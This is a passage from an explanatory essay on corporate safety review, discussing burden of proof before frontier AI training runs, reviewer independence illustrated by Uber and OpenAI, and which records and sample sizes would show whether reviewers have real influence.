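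A firm can give safety reviewers influence without a veto by shifting the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Under such a rule, a project stops unless someone can explain why it is safe enough, so reviewers don't have to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI still regards complete safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

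The Uber case supports the demand that safety reviewers have authority, and even more the demand that they be independent. Uber's head of operations presumably had authority, but also had a test programme to run. OpenAI's cancelled model shows that a company can act on bad test results if its leaders want to, even when its advisory group has no veto. Both companies are unusual, though, and are known for these decisions because something went badly wrong.

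### The records that would settle it

A company could find out whether its safety review matters by keeping the sponsor's first draft of each proposal, the reviewers' objections, the final plan, and the name of anyone who overruled the reviewers. The objections that the sponsor disliked are the most informative. Suppose reviewers objected to 40 out of 200 projects. If the company changed or dropped 36 of these, the reviewers have real influence, but if it changed only four, they have little.

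A safety review may be effective even if it never blocks a deployment, because sponsors may fix problems before the reviewers see them. Comparing first drafts from before and after the company introduced the review would help to show this. If sponsors began to include payment limits and checks by clerks without being asked, the review probably contributed.

The records should also separate the days a project waited for the reviewers from the days the reviewers waited for the sponsor. Otherwise, a sponsor who takes three weeks to answer a question can blame the reviewers for a slow launch.

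The amount of harm the review prevents is harder to measure. A company could assign borderline projects at random to a full review or a short one, and count serious incidents afterwards. But if a full review reduced the share of projects with a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent, researchers would need more than 2,000 projects in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their records. They could also count near misses, which are much more common than serious incidents. Uber's 18 recorded phone violations are an example, and its supervisors would probably have found more if they had watched the videos regularly.
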